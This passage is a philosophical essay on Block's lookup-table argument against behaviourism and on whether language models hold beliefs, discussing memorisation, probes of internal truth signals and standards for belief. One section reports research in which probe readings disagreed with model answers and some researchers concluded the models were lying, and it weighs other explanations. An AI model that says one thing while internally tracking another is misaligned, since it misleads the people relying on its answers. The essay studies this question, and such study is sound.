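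This version would name Paris whenever anyone asked for the capital of France, and would rely on that fact when advising an ambassador where to live. If the judge presented good evidence that the French had moved their capital, the machine's later replies would reflect it. The machine seems to meet all of Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*. One of them allows a model to enter a state that makes a conclusion easier to output later, and the machine's current place in the tree is such a state. A behaviourist who counts only speech has to say that the machine believes Paris is the capital of France.

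A behaviourist who requires bodily action faces the same difficulty, because Block extends the idea to a robot. Suppose the robot's eyes produce pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible picture sequences in a given time is finite, so programmers could in principle store a movement for each one. A nursing robot built like this would go to the drawer for the pills, find it empty and search the room, all by looking up each movement.

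### The size of the table

Nobody could build such a table. Suppose a conversation consists of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, and each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10^(1,000 × log₁₀ 50,000) ≈ 10^(1,000 × 4.699) = 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

Most of these strings are gibberish, which the programmers could leave out, but the machine would still be too large to build. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, admittedly at random, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The tree is smaller because it holds only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. It still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ replies by the end of the hour. By the judge's sixth sentence it already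 needs 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses limits of this kind to defend the Turing test. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how much information a region of space can hold and how quickly signals can cross that region. A huge store takes a long time to search because even light needs time to cross it. In a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he reports that a machine that had memorised its replies could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds".

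So if a machine small enough to fit in a building talks sensibly for an hour on any subject the judge chooses, it isn't Block's table. It must construct its replies from something far smaller than a list of them, though the test doesn't show how. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, together with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as ordinary people, since they misread questions, lose interest and complain about the length of the test. He also suggests restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. This wouldn't help much, because there are more possible strings of 28 such words than atoms in the observable universe, although most of the strings make no sense. The tricks are a more realistic worry, and a good reason to use expert judges and long sessions.

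Block's main reply to the objection about size is that his machine only has to be logically possible. Like the imaginary chemical that fools Hauser's pregnancy test, a physically impossible machine can refute a definition while leaving the test useful in practice. So Shieber's calculation supports the Turing test as evidence, but it doesn't defend the claim that being intelligent, or believing something, consists in having the right dispositions. That claim is supposed to hold in every logically possible case, including a universe large enough to contain the table.

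A behaviourist might try adding a requirement to the definition that the system must not search an impossibly large store. Block reports that Dennett favoured an amendment like this. Block replies that adopting it means conceding his point, because the definition then mentions the internal processing.

Behaviourists could instead drop the claim about every conceivable case and recommend a use of "belief" that suits the things people might actually meet. Block thinks nobody has given any reason to expect a behaviourist notion of intelligence to be useful in psychology. But Schwitzgebel offers a practical reason in the case of belief, which is that people ascribe beliefs mainly to work out what others would do, feel and conclude. If usefulness is the standard, the lookup-table machine is a weak objection because it could never exist.

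### Accepting that the machine believes

The behaviourist can also agree that Block's machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel's balsa-wood believer, which always reacts outwardly like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous, is a more extreme case for this reply, because solid wood has even less going on inside it than a machine that searches a table. A behaviourist who accepts that the wood finds dungarees hideous will readily accept that the machine has beliefs.

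Schwitzgebel would not go that far, because he thinks conscious experience is also part of belief. But he defends the general approach, which he calls superficialism. On this view, a system's machinery affects what it believes only through the dispositions that the machinery supports. He compares belief with personality. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, so someone with the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

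He also imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan. Both are disposed to act, feel and reason as people do who find plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan's mind has a different underlying structure. If "believes" applied only to Trina, people would need another word for what the friends have in common. They would use that word far more often, since it would help them choose a birthday present for either friend, and they could apply it to new acquaintances without knowing how those people's minds worked.

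This is persuasive about creatures whose minds merely work differently from ours, but Block already accepts that such creatures, Martians for example, can be intelligent. If Jordan instead turned out to contain a lookup table that programmers had filled in years ago, one could still choose her present by asking what she thought of dungarees. But many people would feel they had been getting to know the programmers. The balsa wood and Block's accidentally formed table don't arouse this suspicion, because nobody wrote their responses. Intuitions about the accidental table are probably weaker than those about the programmed one, and it is hard to know how much weight they deserve, since nobody has ever dealt with such a table.

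### Whether a language model is a table

Millière and Buckner conclude that a language model is not literally like Block's machine, though the comparison is natural because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. They cite studies which found that models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

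Language models are also far too small to hold a table of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, consists of about 70 billion numbers, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, enough space for a large library.

Millière and Buckner describe more direct evidence that models learn general rules. Researchers trained models only on sentences where the subject stood next to its verb, and the models still chose the right verb form when many words separated the two. They could not have found the right form by looking it up in a list of the training sentences. The experiments with planted facts suggest the same conclusion, though less conclusively. Training a model on a false temperature for baking cakes also changed its answers to related questions, whereas Block's programmers would have to rewrite every reply that depended on the temperature.

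A more careful sceptic accepts that models don't just repeat stored text but thinks they can only fill in gaps between familiar examples. But if a model does fail on unfamiliar problems, that is a failure of behaviour, and Block's machine never fails in that way. Such a failure gives a behaviourist reason to ask more unfamiliar questions, but not to look inside the model.

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, thinks that researchers need to look inside AI systems. He compares AI testing with psychology before the late 1950s, when many psychologists refused to study anything but behaviour. He argues that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that looks up its answers. This is true of a complete table, but any table that somebody could build would soon run out of answers to new questions. The argument is stronger against tests whose questions, or very similar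 ones, appear in a model's training text.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Some philosophers think inner workings matter for belief even where behaviour leaves no doubt. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued against dispositionalism in 2018. Schwitzgebel summarises their position as the view that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying mental architecture and define belief in terms of it.

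Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying this architecture, but he thinks it would produce a science of how humans, or perhaps mammals, believe things. A definition built on it could rule out aliens and machines before anyone had examined them. He adds that psychologists study extraversion scientifically without defining it by the mechanisms behind it. This is a reasonable objection to defining belief by the details of human minds, but it doesn't answer Block, who doesn't require a machine to work as people do and excludes only processing that is far too simple.

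Researchers can examine a language model's workings in more detail than anyone can examine a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should do this because a model's behaviour is a limited guide to its beliefs. It isn't clear that a model has preferences, and a model cannot spend what it wins in a bet. More recent experiments with bets and medical decisions suggest that behaviour is a better guide than this argument implies, at least for the strongest models. But the experiments don't show whether anything inside a model keeps track of what is true.

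The usual tool for finding out is a probe, a small program that reads some of the numbers inside a model while the model processes a sentence. A simple probe calculates a score,

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of numbers it reads from the model. Researchers choose *w* and *b* so that *s* is above zero for true sentences and below zero for false ones. The probe never sees the sentence, so if it sorts new sentences correctly, the numbers in *h* must carry information about whether they are true. Researchers can also add some multiple of *w* to *h*, which pushes the model's internal state towards "true" or "false", and see whether its answers change.

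Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating an internal state of this kind as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Their earlier work shows why one standard is not enough. Other researchers had trained probes that classified simple statements as true or false with over 80 per cent accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they included some negated sentences in the training data. The probes had tracked something that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth. Other properties, such as being easy to confirm online, are harder to separate from truth because researchers can only test a probe on statements whose truth is already well established.

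In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards. They placed probes on the main stream of numbers that passes through a model and on individual attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

| Standard | What it requires | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks sentences correctly where one would expect the model to know the answer | Strong in large models |
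| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Pushing the state towards true or false reliably changed behaviour |
| Coherence | The state treats rewordings alike, and fits together across negations and combinations of sentences | Moderate in all the models |
| Uniformity | The state works in the same way for different subjects | Present when the probes had trained on varied data |

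Single attention heads gave especially encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories, including a minimal form of functionalism. The evidence is considerably better than that from the early probes. The uniformity result needs careful interpretation, because training a probe on many subjects inevitably selects for whatever they have in common. The result shows that the model contains a common signal, but not that the model relies on it for every subject.

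Moderate coherence doesn't have to count as failure, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree and studying where it breaks down. It also distinguishes a belief's strength from its stability among the model's other beliefs. A probe might give "Madrid is the capital of Spain" a very high score without showing how long the model would keep to it in an argument.

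### When a probe and an answer disagree

Researchers have found that a probe's results sometimes differ from a model's answers, and that the probe tends to be more accurate. Some concluded that the models were lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked whether these differences could have other causes. One reason for caution is that researchers train probes on sentences already sorted into true and false. A probe may therefore be able to extract information that the model itself makes little use of, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use is so important.

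A probe's reading can also change with what the model has just read. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the internal directions researchers had described as beliefs are sensitive to context. This may be appropriate, since a believer should respond to new information. But the model might instead be going along with a story, and we can't tell which from one reading.

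Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, develop this into a general objection. Someone who has invited twelve people to dinner may cook for twelve while doubting that they will all come. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without believing it. Acceptance guides behaviour, can concern any subject and has to be fairly coherent, so an internal state of acceptance could meet the standards for belief. But acceptance and belief vary differently. The host would stop assuming there will be twelve guests if somebody asked her to bet on it, whereas a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same when the stakes change. Friedman and Duede argue that to tell the two apart in a model, researchers have to observe it in many situations, varying its instructions, its tools and what it remembers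 of the conversation.

They support this with an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers studied them by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised only by watching the fish hunt that such broad signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers may not know what to look for inside a language model until they know what it does.

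Friedman and Duede don't reject internal measurements, and the best of these already depend on behaviour. To show that a model uses an internal state, researchers alter the state and watch what the model does. A probe that has passed such tests can reasonably count as evidence against a particular answer. Suppose a user has talked a model into saying that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, while a well-tested probe still marks "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as true. If the model then sends a traveller to an embassy in Madrid, the probe was right, and the model hadn't really changed its mind. But if the model treats Barcelona as the capital in everything it says from then on, and no instruction or pressure explains this, a behaviourist will conclude that the probe measures something else, such as what most people say.

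Block, by contrast, thinks that what researchers find inside a machine could outweigh all its behaviour. Applying the four standards to his table leads to the same verdict as his. Nothing in the table marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and changing one entry would alter only one reply at one point in one conversation, so it would fail the standards of use and uniformity even though no judge could fault its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation of truth. Strict behaviourism is one of these accounts, and a strict behaviourist would say that opening the machine had shown how it produces its answers but had changed nothing about what it believes.
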